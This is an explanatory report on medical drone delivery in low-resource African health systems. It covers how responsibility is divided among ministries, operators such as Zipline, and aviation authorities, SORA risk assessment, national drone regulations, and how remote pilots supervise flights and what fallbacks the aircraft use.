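# Failures and accountability in autonomous medical delivery in low-resource health systems

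## How medical drone delivery works and who is responsible for each part

A medical delivery drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies a planned route autonomously and drops or lands a small load of blood, vaccines or medicines at a clinic. The best-known service began in Rwanda in 2016, when the government hired Zipline, an American robotics company, to fly blood to hospitals that could be hours away by road. Zipline and a few smaller companies have since brought drone delivery to Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and elsewhere, and the cargo now includes antivenom, routine medicines and laboratory samples.

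Several parties share the work of delivering medicines by drone. Typically a ministry owns the medicines, a company stores and flies them, an aviation authority permits the flights, and a nurse collects the box outside. Explaining a failed delivery therefore starts with working out whose part failed.

### One order of blood

When a hospital in Rwanda runs out of a blood type, its doctors decide what a patient needs, and its staff order it from a distribution centre by phone, text message or WhatsApp. Up to this point, the process depends on the hospital noticing the shortage in time and asking for the right product.

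The centre can send only what it has in stock. The national blood bank restocks Zipline's Rwandan centres two or three times a week, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care*. The government owns the supplies, while Zipline handles inventory, packing and flights, according to Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026). The blood bank therefore has to supply enough blood. The operator, the organisation that runs the flights and holds the permission to do so, has to know what it has in stock and tell the hospital quickly when it cannot fill an order.

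*Zipline International blood drone delivery service* (Bainbridge, 2019) gives the fullest public account of what happens next. A Zipline worker packs up to three units of blood into a disposable cardboard box with bubble wrap and a paper parachute. A colleague scans the QR code on the package to check the destination and the aircraft, then loads it. Others fit the wings and battery, look for damage and use an app to test the moving parts. In the "Crow's Nest", another employee acts as the remote pilot, the person who monitors one or more drones from a distance and can send them a few commands. This employee also obtains clearance from Rwandan air traffic control. Someone then launches the aircraft from a catapult.

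The drone follows a pre-set path, mostly beyond visual line of sight, which means that no one responsible for the aircraft can see it. Near the hospital it descends, circles a few hundred feet up and releases the box. By then, a Zipline employee has told the hospital that the blood is arriving, and staff go outside to collect it. The drone returns to its base, where a wire catches it in mid-air.

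Bainbridge described no step at which the hospital reports what it received. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* (Adjei-Banuah, Ismaguel and colleagues, 2026) cites a Rwandan study in which transit damaged fewer than 1% of blood units, so somebody does check at least some of the time. But a flight log can show only that a box left the aircraft, so a service needs a receipt from the ward to show that usable blood arrived there.

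That Rwandan study, by Nisingizwe and colleagues, has the best timing data, covering 12,733 blood orders flown between March 2017 and December 2019. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use* reports a mean delivery time of 49.6 minutes including preparation, compared with a median of two hours for a driver. Excluding preparation, the median drone time was 41 minutes. Pierre Kayitana, Zipline's director in Rwanda, now promises delivery anywhere in the country in under 30 minutes. That is a company figure rather than a measurement like the study's, though the network may well have become faster since 2019.

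### What the aircraft does by itself

Kayitana told NPR that the drone has AI software and "can make its own decision on how to avoid the wind". Bainbridge described less autonomy in 2019, with a route fixed before launch, a flight path high enough to need no obstacle avoidance, and even a pre-set holding pattern for making way for other aircraft. Both accounts may be accurate for the aircraft in use at the time. In both, people decide what the drone carries, which hospital receives it and whether to launch, and the drone's autonomy is limited to how it gets there.

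The aircraft can respond to some failures in flight without human input. The 2019 model had two motors and could keep flying on one if the other stopped. It also had backup power, communication and navigation systems. Keenan Wyrobek, Zipline's co-founder, told Bainbridge that these features work automatically and that nobody on the ground could tell they were working. He made one exception, the parachute that brings down the whole aircraft. Zipline uses it when the backups fail, when the weather is too severe to continue, or when the aviation authorities order it to clear the airspace immediately.

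A drone's parachute may open because the backups have failed or because an official wants the airspace cleared. The first is a fallback, an action the system takes by itself when something goes wrong, while the second begins with a human order. It is unclear from Bainbridge's account who or what triggers the parachute in each case, which an investigator would want to know.

In these services, "autonomous" means that the aircraft flies and reacts automatically within limits that engineers set beforehand. It does not choose its own goals. When a delivery fails, the cause should be the weather, a broken part, an engineer's design, or a decision that an identifiable person made or failed to make.

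### Who answers for what

Put the steps together with the institutions behind them, and a service on Zipline's model divides up roughly like this.

| Party | What it controls | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | The order and the collection of the box | Ordering too late; using emergency orders for routine goods |
| National blood bank or medical store | What reaches the distribution centre | Leaving the centre without a needed product |
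| Operator | Inventory, packing, maintenance, launch, monitoring | Sending the wrong box; launching an unfit aircraft |
| Aircraft maker | Design, software, built-in limits | A defect that every aircraft shares |
| Aviation authority and air traffic control | Permission to fly and access to the airspace | Missing a hazard; issuing permits late |
| Health ministry | The contract, the sites it covers, the payments | Unpaid bills; clinics outside the network |
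| Donor | Money for centres and equipment | Withdrawing before the state can pay |

Zipline fills two of these rows because it both builds and flies its aircraft. It also keeps the inventory, so it holds most of the records anyone would need to judge its performance. In one arrangement in Malawi, an international aid agency worked with the government and contracted a drone company to fly. This adds oversight of the operator, but also another party that can shift blame to the others.

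### The services in late 2026

Zipline raised $1.5 billion from investors on 5 November 2026 and plans to open at least 20 new African distribution centres within two years, according to allAfrica's *Zipline Hires Uber Executive to Lead Expansion Across Africa* (2026). *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports that the company had made more than two million deliveries in six countries by 2026. It has worked in five African countries.

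Rwanda has two centres, and a third should open soon with American funding. Kayitana says that a drone leaves every 50 seconds on average. If that rate held around the clock, it would come to about 630,000 flights a year, nearly a third of the two million deliveries made worldwide in a decade, so the figure may describe busy hours or a recent surge. Ghana had six centres by 2021, serving over 2,200 health facilities, but Zipline suspended three of them in 2025 when the government fell behind on its bills. Nigeria's three centres, in Kaduna, Cross River and Bayelsa states, serve more than 1,300 facilities and about 6 million people, according to allAfrica's *Zipline prévoit une expansion au Nigeria pour atteindre 100 millions de personnes* (2026), and the company wants 15 there by 2028. For Kenya, Adjei-Banuah and colleagues had only one media report as a source.

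The largest change is coming in Côte d'Ivoire, where the state and Zipline signed a contract for ten centres in December 2025, according to Gide (2026), the law firm that advised Zipline. The Council of Ministers approved it on 25 November 2026, as the news site Ivorian.net also reported (*Côte d’Ivoire*, 2026). Only the pilot centre at Daloa operates so far. Three more should follow in Biankouma, San Pedro and Kouto, then another six, including one in Abidjan. The partnership runs for eight years (Whitehead, 2026, *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Eight-Year Zipline Expansion*) and should supply a third of the population (Onukwue, 2026, *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery*).

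Malawi's services are smaller, and it is unclear whether they still operate. *Improving access to medicines in rural Malawi*, by the German company Wingcopter, lists more than 2,150 delivery flights and 2,300 kg of supplies for an area of 500,000 people, paid for partly by Germany and the European Union. These figures are undated, so they don't show whether the flights continue. The Australian company Swoop Aero also flew in Malawi, with the non-profit VillageReach. The studies that Adjei-Banuah and colleagues cite for that work date from 2019 and 2024, too old to show whether Swoop Aero is still trading. A ministry or donor considering either company should first ask for recent accounts and a recent flight record.

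### What a low-resource setting changes

Where the roads are bad enough to justify drones, a buyer who is unhappy with the operator often has no comparable alternative, whereas it could usually replace an ordinary courier. A ministry that suspends the operator cuts off deliveries to its own clinics. NPR reported that when Noella Mukanoheli was nine months pregnant and bleeding, an ambulance took two hours to carry her about ten miles to hospital. Two drones then brought the blood she needed within minutes.

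Where roads are usable, even if poor, a health ministry has more bargaining power with a drone operator. If it keeps its motorcycles running, it has a backup and can threaten to use them instead of drones. *Drone medical deliveries in low and moderate income countries* (Harshe, Trostle and Teoh) describes a comparison in Malawi in which drones cost more than motorcycles under three of four test conditions, mainly because a motorcycle could carry more laboratory samples per trip.

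Oversight requires expertise, which is scarce. Adjei-Banuah and colleagues found that legal ambiguity, administrative delay or fragmented authority held back drone services in Cameroon, Malawi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire. Even in Rwanda, which has a reputation for welcoming drones, negotiations with the civil aviation authority took twelve months. Most operators are international companies, so the engineers who understand the aircraft may work on another continent, and a small authority has to rely on them to explain their own product. One of the reviewed studies found that drone companies in Ghana and Malawi hired experienced local health workers at higher salaries, which worsened the shortage at the clinics the companies served.

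Under a scheme announced in November 2025, the US State Department committed up to $150 million for infrastructure, and five African countries committed up to $400 million in user fees, according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Drones médicaux Côte d'Ivoire* (2026). Zipline must therefore satisfy the State Department and these countries, rather than patients, as its funders. The US government has meanwhile cut about $200 million from aid groups that provide food and health care in rural Rwanda. A Save the Children programme manager there feared that some of the charity's facilities for pregnant women and children would close, in which case drones could not supply them.

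Patients are in the weakest position to hold anyone accountable. Mukanoheli lost consciousness on the way to hospital, and two months after the birth she did not have enough food to breastfeed her son. Someone in her circumstances is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and if the blood had never come, her family might not have learned that a distribution centre was involved. Researchers have also paid little attention to community perspectives, as Adjei-Banuah and colleagues note.

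### Two kinds of failure

Medical drone deliveries can fail in two ways, which require different investigators. The first is a flight failure, in which the aircraft crashes, strays off course, or comes down somewhere it should not. Wind brought one drone down in Lake Malawi. Harshe and colleagues describe two accidents, neither of which caused significant damage, during a trial that Wingcopter and Swoop Aero flew in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific.

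In a supply failure, the patient does not get the product, regardless of how the aircraft performed. The best-documented cases are in Ghana. Ethnographers there found centres with repeated stock-outs, periods in which a clinic or warehouse has none of an item it should hold. Burchardt and Ameso called the result "connectivity without stock". Burchardt and Umlauf found that non-emergency items made up 80% of monthly deliveries. They also found that clinics used up their emergency orders on routine goods early in the month and had none left for emergencies. In a later survey of Ghanaian health staff, 80.9% said that drone deliveries arrived on time, but only 33.1% agreed that drones reduced gaps in the supply chain.

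Flight safety and delivery can also have different outcomes on the same flight. If a drone parachutes into a field and nobody is hurt, the safety fallback has worked and an aviation authority may be satisfied, but the hospital still has no blood. If the drone crashes on its way home, the aviation authority has an accident to investigate, even though the patient has already had the transfusion. So a good flight safety record doesn't show that orders were filled. Rwanda has at least one check that starts from the patient. Its health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, says the government investigates every maternal death and treats supplies as a critical part of the lessons. These investigations would catch some supply failures, but only after a woman has died.

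### How much evidence there is

Little has been published on medical drone delivery in sub-Saharan Africa, and most of it covers Ghana. Adjei-Banuah and colleagues searched English and French sources up to February 2026 and found 29 documents that met their criteria. Sixteen cover Ghana and two cover Rwanda, which has the older Zipline service. Twenty-two are peer-reviewed articles, four are technical reports and three are press releases or news items. The reviewers did not grade the quality of any of them.

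The Ghanaian evidence is also less varied than one might expect from 16 papers, because at least five of them share two co-authors, Kremer and Haruna. One of those five reported the most striking result, a 56% fall in maternal deaths in the Ashanti region, but found no significant change in neonatal deaths. Estimates of lives saved by vaccine deliveries vary widely. One model estimated that the drones saved four children in its study districts in 2021, while a study of the Western North region estimated about 727 potential lives saved. Much of that gap must come from assumptions about what would have happened without the drones.

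A study in Rwanda has a stronger design. In *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues (2026) compared hospitals before and after they joined the service, making use of their different joining dates. They found large falls in hospital deaths from trauma and from heavy bleeding after childbirth. An earlier version of the paper put the second fall at 51%. *Mapping the research landscape* treats what appears to be the same figure as unconfirmed because it had not appeared in peer-reviewed literature. Journal publication answers part of that objection, but no independent team has yet repeated the result.

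The larger gap for accountability is in what researchers measured. Adjei-Banuah and colleagues sorted the reported outcomes into delivery time, access, health, supply-chain performance and acceptability, with no category for accident rates.

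## Approving a drone service before it flies

An aviation authority has to decide whether a delivery drone is safe enough before the drone has flown over the country's towns. For an airliner, the authority would check the design against detailed standards and rely on the pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Few such standards fit a delivery drone, which has no pilot on board to watch for traffic. Most countries therefore require drones to stay within sight of their pilots, so a delivery company needs either an exemption or permission under rules written for longer flights.

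### From application to permission

Rwanda publishes its application documents, so its approval steps are easy to follow. A company declares its drones to the police when they enter the country and registers them with the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority (RCAA). Its remote pilots obtain Rwandan certificates. The company also needs an activity permit before it starts flying (RCAA, *Unmanned Aircraft*), and a commercial service needs an operator certificate. To get the certificate, the company sends a letter, a risk assessment and a description of the planned operation (RCAA, *Unmanned Operator Certificate*).

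On the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority's *UAS Concept of Operation form*, the applicant marks the boundaries of the operation and describes the aircraft, its crew and the weather it can fly in. Under several headings on autonomy, the applicant explains how much of the flight is automated, how software updates are checked, and what happens if the drone loses its radio link. The applicant also describes any flight over people not involved in the operation, and the flight termination system, which stops the motors and opens a parachute when the aircraft passes a set limit.

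The form follows performance-based regulation, in which the rules set the level of safety an operator must show and let the operator choose the equipment. It does not require a particular parachute or specify a maximum failure rate, so the quality of an approval depends on how well the official judges the operator's answers.

According to Visit Rwanda's *Drones* page, processing takes an average of two months for an operator certificate and two to four weeks for an activity permit. Those averages presumably include applications from film crews and surveyors. Zipline's first approval took about 18 months from the concept to the first flights.

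### How SORA works

The best-known method for the risk assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, developed it and published the latest version, 2.5, in May 2024 (JARUS, 2024).

SORA starts from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which JARUS chose to match the risk that crewed aircraft pose to people below. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them. The more people a drone could hit, the less often its operator is allowed to lose control of it. JARUS counts any crash or unplanned parachute descent as a loss of control, even if nobody is hurt.

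In step 1, the applicant maps the planned route, a margin around it in which the drone can recover from an error, and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if it can't recover.

Step 2 gives the flight a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people beneath it. A drone with a wingspan of up to 3 metres and a top speed of up to 35 metres per second is in class 3 over remote country and class 7 over a dense city centre. The most crowded stretch sets the class for the whole route.

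In step 3 the applicant can subtract points from the class for mitigations. Flying when few people are about can take off up to two points, and so can a parachute that softens the impact. The applicant can also claim points if roofs shelter people or observers watch the ground. Each point represents roughly a tenfold cut in risk. If the class is still above 7, the flight is too risky for SORA, and the drone may need the kind of certification crewed aircraft go through.

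Steps 4 to 6 deal with other aircraft. The applicant finds the air risk class, which runs from "a" for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly use to "d" for the busiest, and can lower it by flying only in quiet hours or within agreed boundaries. The resulting class determines how well a drone flying beyond visual line of sight must detect and avoid traffic, with no requirement in class a.

Step 7 combines the ground and air classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove. Step 8 adds requirements for keeping a runaway drone out of neighbouring areas. Step 9 applies 17 safety objectives on matters such as design, maintenance, training and human error. These objectives are stricter at higher SAILs. In step 10, the applicant assembles the evidence for the authority.

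JARUS rates a safeguard both on how well it reduces risk and on how sure the authority can be of that, and uses the lower of the two ratings. For low assurance, the applicant declares that the safeguard is good enough, and the authority may ask to see the evidence. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, typically from tests or past flights. For high assurance, a competent third party, which can be the authority itself, must verify the safeguard. An excellent parachute supported only by a declaration therefore rates as low, and a parachute rated low earns no points.

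SORA leaves out several things that matter to a medical service. It does not assess whether a delivery, such as blood, will arrive. It does not cover dangerous goods, including hazardous medical samples, so a company needs a separate approval to carry such samples back from a clinic. It doesn't yet cover collisions between two drones, although JARUS expects an operator with many aircraft to have its own way of keeping them apart. It also excludes the risk to people who are involved in the operation and have accepted that risk, who may include the nurse collecting the delivery.

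### Why the route matters

A simple sum shows how strongly the risk depends on who is below. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator loses control once in every 10,000 flight hours, that the falling drone hits an area of 10 square metres, and that there are 100 people per square kilometre, all out of doors. That is 0.0001 people per square metre, so the expected number of people struck per flight hour is:

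1/10,000 × 10 × 0.0001 = 1/10,000,000

This comes to one person struck per 10 million flight hours. Over a market with 10,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone would strike one person per 100,000 hours. The table shows these results next to the class that JARUS gives, before any mitigations, to a drone measuring up to 3 metres and flying at up to 35 metres per second.

| People per square kilometre | Flight hours per person struck | SORA ground risk class |
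|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 million | 4 |
| 100 | 10 million | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 6 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 7 |

SORA's target of one death per million hours falls between the estimated rates for the countryside and the market. The comparison is rough, because not everyone struck would die, while a winged drone that slid along the ground could sweep far more than 10 square metres. By these estimates, an operator with this failure rate could fly over farmland without changes, but would need to make the market flight about ten times safer. It could lose control less often, fit a parachute that prevents nine deaths in ten, or fly around the market.

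Flying around crowded markets is often the cheapest option. If the drone spent 1% of its time over such markets and the rest over the countryside, that 1% would account for half of the people struck. The trip's average would still be one person per 5 million hours, comfortably within the target. JARUS therefore has good reason to judge a route by its most crowded stretch rather than its average. A population map based on where people live may miss a weekly market. JARUS lets applicants correct the map with local knowledge, but a company has little incentive to volunteer a correction that raises its risk class.

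Speed also affects a drone's class. Rwanda's 2018 rules allow drones to fly at up to 100 miles per hour, about 45 metres per second. Any drone that can fly that fast, however small, moves up one class at every population density. Over the market it would start at class 8, which is beyond SORA's limit unless the operator earned a one-point reduction.

The least certain number in the calculation is how often the operator loses control of a drone. By a standard statistical rule, an operator would need about 30,000 flight hours without a single loss of control to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 10,000 hours. A new operator won't have flown that much, and hours flown with an older model or older software may not count for much. The authority therefore has to rely on design documents, tests and demonstrations, most of which come from the operator.

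The number of crashes at a given rate also depends on how much a network flies. A network that flew 500,000 hours a year at this rate would lose control of 50 drones a year. Over the countryside in the example, it would strike one person every 20 years. An authority that had accepted that risk to people might still have to explain a crash almost every week.

### Which version is in force, and who uses it

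Version 2.5 of the SORA risk assessment methodology entered European Union rules on 29 September 2025. Finnish regulator Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026) adds that version 2.0 remains valid and that Finland accepts applications under either. A ministry that receives a European company's safety file should therefore check which version the company used.

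Rwanda is the clearest case in Africa. In a talk to other regulators in December 2018, before SORA 2.0 came out, the head of aviation safety at Rwanda's regulator, Andrew Mutabaruka, listed SORA as part of the country's drone rules and described three levels of operation: basic, specific and complex (Mutabaruka (2018), in *Rwanda's UAS Regulations*). Those rules, known as Part 27, still apply, but Rwanda's application form requires only an "Operational Risk Assessment", with no method specified, so it is unclear whether the country has moved to version 2.5.

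Officials from the aviation authorities of Ghana, Cameroon and South Africa contributed to version 2.5, so those authorities know the method, though they may not require it. Employees of Zipline and Swoop Aero also contributed, which means that companies helped write the test that regulators may apply to them. This is common in aviation, where manufacturers have much of the expertise.

### Rwanda's performance-based rules

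Rwanda published its first drone rules in 2015, and they were too restrictive for Zipline's long flights. The government got around this by classing Zipline's drones as state aircraft, which come under different rules. The fullest account of this is the World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018). The Forum helped draft Rwanda's later rules, so it was partly judging its own work.

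Before approving any flights, the aviation authority inspected Zipline's site and reviewed the training of the staff who monitor the drones. In one demonstration, the drones had to hold their assigned altitudes and keep to a 10-kilometre route while observers followed them. In another, a drone had to circle for an hour and still deliver its blood cold. Zipline also argued that air traffic was so light that the risk of a collision would be negligible even if its drones could not detect other aircraft. The authority then approved each route and each hospital separately.

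The cabinet approved the new rules in January 2018. *Making space for drones* (Lockhart, While and colleagues, 2021) lists four conditions for flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Air traffic control must approve the operation. The drone must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft and cope with changing weather. It must fly from an established site or one that meets set standards, and its pilots must have a direct telephone line to air traffic control. "Highly automated" operations also need permission from the National Civil Aviation Security Committee. According to *How To Navigate BVLOS Regulations in Africa*, from the trade publication Autonomy Global, drones must also stay within radio line of sight unless the authority grants special approval, which restricts flights in a country of steep hills.

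These rules were hard to apply at scale. Zipline's contract was due to grow from 21 hospitals to 473 sites, and its chief operating officer, Will Hetzler, told the Forum that this meant nearly 500 new SORA reviews, which would take five years. Version 2.5 allows an authority to give a general approval if the operator has a reliable procedure for choosing safe routes. The operator then decides how close each route comes to a market, and the authority has to check the procedure and a sample of the routes.

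### Malawi's test corridor

Malawi began by providing a place to fly drones rather than by writing rules for them. From 2014 the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF, worked with the government on using drones to speed up HIV tests for infants. The first test route ran between a hospital laboratory in the capital, Lilongwe, and a health centre 9.7 kilometres away by air, or 17 by road. In December 2016 UNICEF and the aviation authority set up a separate test corridor, placed to avoid the international airport's approach and departure paths.

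Companies from any country could apply to fly in Malawi's drone corridor. They called air traffic control at the start of each operation, and the aviation authority warned other pilots whenever the corridor was active. A company that proved itself there could then ask to fly elsewhere in the country, but it would need an operator certificate to run a regular delivery service. By 2018, according to the World Economic Forum, the corridor had become a gateway to the rest of Malawi.

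A corridor is a sensible start for an authority with few engineers. Officials can watch a drone fly, and see what happens when something goes wrong, before it goes near a crowd. Companies also face the same test, so a local start-up can compare itself with a foreign one. However, a few hundred flights in a corridor provide little evidence about rare failures, as the 30,000-hour figure above shows. A quiet corridor is also unlike a national network, which has crowded towns, tired staff and dozens of aircraft in the air. Malawi's operator certificate therefore has to depend on more than successful test flights.

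### Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya

Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya all have written rules for drones, although people often describe them as granting permission case by case. For Nigeria, that description is out of date. According to the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2023) page, the country's current regulations on remotely piloted aircraft, Part 21, took effect on 22 September 2023 and cover certification, registration, operations and surveillance.

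An operator in Nigeria goes through the stages in the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *The Five Phase Process Certification for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operator Certificate* (2023), which begin before the formal application. Aviation authorities commonly use a five-phase process for airlines too: early discussions, a formal application, a document review, an inspection with demonstrations, and certification. The Nigerian authority's earlier guidance, *Five Phases of ROC Certification Process* (2019), let it consider other procedures case by case if the applicant could show that they were at least as safe.

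Part 28 of the Ghana Civil Aviation Authority's *Ghana Civil Aviation (Safety) Directives, 2016* (2016) covers remotely piloted aircraft. Even so, Zipline's contract reached parliament before the company had all its regulatory approvals, and in 2018 parliament deferred its vote partly for that reason. The delay was reasonable, because once a government has committed money to a service, its health ministry wants the flights to start, and the aviation authority comes under pressure to approve them. A ministry can avoid this by making the contract conditional on the permit.

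Kenya issued drone regulations in October 2017, amended them that December and replaced them in 2020. Kenya Law's page for the *Civil Aviation (Remote Piloted Aircraft Systems) Regulations, 2017* (2017) still labels its text the latest version of that legal notice, so an applicant could mistake it for the current rules.

In practice Rwanda also judges each operator individually, so its approach differs less from case-by-case permission than it may appear. The important difference is whether a company can find out beforehand what it will have to show. If officials don't write the criteria down, later applicants can't learn from earlier ones, and outsiders can't tell whether the authority treated applicants alike. An authority that wants written criteria can start with the model regulations from ICAO (2020), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. These draw on the rules of five countries,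 including Vanuatu, which has far fewer people than Rwanda.

### Why Tanzania closed its airspace and Rwanda opened its own

Lockhart and colleagues interviewed people and visited sites in Tanzania and Rwanda in 2018. The neighbouring countries both attracted drone companies and donors and followed international aviation standards. But Tanzania tightened its rules until regular deliveries became very difficult, while Rwanda built a national network with a single company.

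Tanzania closed its national parks to drones in 2014, but until 2017 it had no standard procedure for permitting drone flights. A project to map Zanzibar, supported by the World Bank, made more than 3,000 flights, all within sight of the pilots. Delivery drones usually have to fly farther than the pilot can see, and in January 2017 the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority barred such flights without its exceptional permission. It also allowed autonomous flights only for government operations with special permission. Commercial operators had to bring someone from the defence ministry, and later needed vetting by the intelligence services. A proposal for a medical network run by Zipline did not go ahead.

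The authority had reason to be cautious. It had one radar station, which covered a quarter of the country's airspace, and paid Kenya to monitor the rest. Its officials said they supported useful projects that met the standards, and they allowed Wingcopter a six-month trial of medical deliveries to an island in Lake Victoria. Operators described a slow, opaque process in which personal connections mattered more than published criteria. One had spent about $50,000 on survey equipment and feared the state could ban drones overnight.

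In October 2018 the World Bank led a large drone event on Lake Victoria, partly to win over the regulators. Companies flew drones along a 22-kilometre corridor over open water. The regulators were largely unimpressed, and stricter national rules came out six weeks later. The organisers moved the next event to Rwanda.

The World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety* page gives a different impression, quoting a Tanzanian aviation official at the Lake Victoria event as saying that Tanzania had taken Rwanda's framework as a model. The official may well have meant it, but the rules that followed were restrictive, and a government that borrows another's text can still use it to refuse approval.

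Although Rwanda was open to drones, the state controlled who could own one, and its forces could shoot down any that flew without permission. Lockhart and colleagues argue that this control made the network possible, because officials could open corridors to one trusted company while keeping everyone else out. A steering group that included the military and the security agencies reported to the president's office. A Zipline representative told the researchers that planning and permission took less than two years, compared with five to ten in most countries. That is the company's estimate, but the high-level backing must have saved time.

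This makes Rwanda a difficult model to copy. Another government could adopt the text of Part 27 within months, but it might not have, or want, the same control over its airspace. The study also describes only the situation in 2018, and two countries are too few to show which of their many differences mattered most.

### Did Zipline get special treatment?

Rwanda has been criticized for giving Zipline exemptions that local operators could not get, and the unequal treatment is well documented. From 2016 until the new rules came in, Zipline's drones flew long distances as "state aircraft", while the authority could approve other companies only for small drones within sight of their pilots. Only two operators had access to the airspace, Zipline and a Rwandan company called Charis UAS. The classification was also doubtful, because the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation,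 reserves the term "state aircraft" for military, customs and police services, and Zipline is an American company that was delivering blood under contract.

The evidence that Rwanda denied the same status to local companies is much weaker. Neither the Forum nor Lockhart and colleagues mention a local company that asked for it. Charis took aerial photographs and surveyed crops, which it could mostly do with its drones in sight. Its founder, Eric Rutayisire, welcomed the 2018 rules, and the company made over 1,200 mapping flights that year. Even under equal rules, Zipline had no comparable competitor. The EastAfrican's *New policies open up the space for unmanned aircraft business in Rwanda* (September 2018) reported that there were still only a handful of private operators and too few skilled staff. Toyota, Wingcopter and Airbus also tried to enter Rwanda, but none had matched Zipline's commercial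 success by the time of Lockhart and colleagues' study. By then Zipline had a government contract, two bases and years of flight data, which a newcomer would struggle to match under any rules.

A more serious concern is whether the authority could have refused. Hetzler explained that Zipline first persuades a local institution, in this case the health ministry, to argue for the project, because it prefers not to approach an aviation authority as a foreign company. An inspector who rejected Zipline's application would also have been blocking a project backed by President Kagame's office. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Rwanda* page, updated in February 2026, explains that a 2006 law had the authority running airports and air navigation as well as regulating them. Rwanda began to separate these roles in 2017, after Zipline had started flying, and a 2019 law gave the authority regulatory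 functions.

The authority also depended on Zipline for information. The company supplied the flight data, built the safety case and developed the certification for its own operators. An authority with no experience of delivery drones could ask good questions but would have struggled to check the answers on its own.

Supporters of close cooperation reply that nobody knew how to approve such a service in 2015, so the regulator and the company had to work it out together. They have a point, because a rule written in advance might have required equipment that did not exist or missed a hazard that only test flights would reveal. The Rwandan authority used the 18 months to watch the drones fly, and it began with 21 hospitals rather than the whole country.

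Switzerland's aviation office, which had more expertise than Rwanda's regulator, worked closely with Matternet, an American company that wanted to fly medical samples between hospitals. At first the office would not let the drones fly even over cows. It tested the parachute system first-hand and asked for so many technical changes that the customer, Swiss Post, looked for other manufacturers. Its expertise did not prevent a Matternet drone from crashing in Zurich in 2019, but the office could tell the company to change its aircraft and make it wait until it had. The accounts of Rwanda include inspections, demonstrations and delays, but no case in which the authority made Zipline redesign something.

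Zipline's special status was therefore defensible as a way to begin, but it would have been fairer if the government had published the conditions and invited other companies to meet them. The authority's dependence on the company is harder to fix, because a small country can't easily hire engineers who understand autonomous aircraft. However, SORA lets an authority name an outside body to verify an operator's evidence. Since Zipline flies similar aircraft in several African countries, their regulators could share one team of reviewers and pay for it out of application fees.

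## Supervising flights and overriding the aircraft

Once an authority has approved a drone service, a remote pilot has to watch the flights. The pilot rarely steers but can use an override, a command that stops or changes what the automatic system is doing. Whether an override protects anyone depends on what the pilot can see, how many other drones need attention, and how fast the problem develops.

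### What the pilot sees and can do

The most detailed public descriptions of a Zipline pilot's screen come from the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the conditions it sets for test flights. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) requires the control station to show each drone's altitude, position, direction and flight mode in real time, and to alert the pilot if the system degrades or the control link drops. *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which covers a separate set of test flights, adds speed, battery condition and the quality of the control and navigation signals, plus an alert when a drone leaves its permitted area. Both waivers cover Zipline's newer short-range drone, so the screens in Rwanda or Ghana may look different.

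At Zipline's control centre in North Carolina, pilots monitor the airspace, the weather and the condition of the aircraft. They can override a drone's flight path if bad weather or another aircraft gets in the way, according to Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*. They mostly choose from manoeuvres that engineers have prepared, such as circling. UST Media reports that Zipline designates places for drones to circle on each route.

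Bainbridge's 2019 account did not specify who triggers the parachute that brings down the whole aircraft. According to a later company statement, sUAS News' *Zipline's Approach to Safety* (2022), either the operators or the onboard computers can trigger it. The flight log should therefore record which of them did, because a pilot's mistake and a software fault need different remedies.

On paper, the pilot is responsible for the decision. A US job advertisement, Zipline's *Fleet Commander (Remote Pilot in Command)*, gives the pilot "the final safety call for multiple concurrent aircraft". The same person also tracks on-time delivery and deliveries per hour. Grounding ten drones because a cloud might be dangerous will lower both numbers for that shift, so someone else should review such decisions before they affect the pilot's appraisal.

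### Hold, return, land, parachute

When a drone detects a fault or loses contact with its pilot, the software turns to its fallbacks. They run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. **Hold.** The drone circles or hovers while another aircraft passes or the link recovers.
2. **Return.** It abandons the delivery and flies back to base.
3. **Land.** A drone that can land vertically comes down at a prepared site. Zipline's long-range drone can't do this, because it needs the wire at its base to catch it.
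4. **Parachute.** The motors stop and the aircraft descends where it is.

Zipline's *What is happening when a pod or drone lands by parachute?*, written for customers of its newer service, explains that a drone with a problem normally abandons the delivery and flies to the nearest dock, but the software sometimes skips that step and opens the parachute immediately. If a drone loses its link, both FAA waivers require it to follow a predetermined route to regain contact and, if that fails, a set procedure.

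A test in March 2025 showed that the pilot may have little part in handling a failure during flight. Zipline engineers cut power to one motor of a drone returning from a delivery. New software then made the drone less stable because it timed its corrections badly. The drone reached its dock but could not complete the docking manoeuvre, so the software cut the motors and opened the parachute. The pilot alerted the ground team, and the other drones at the site stopped flying. The software had been making corrections about every 20 milliseconds, far too fast for a person to take over.

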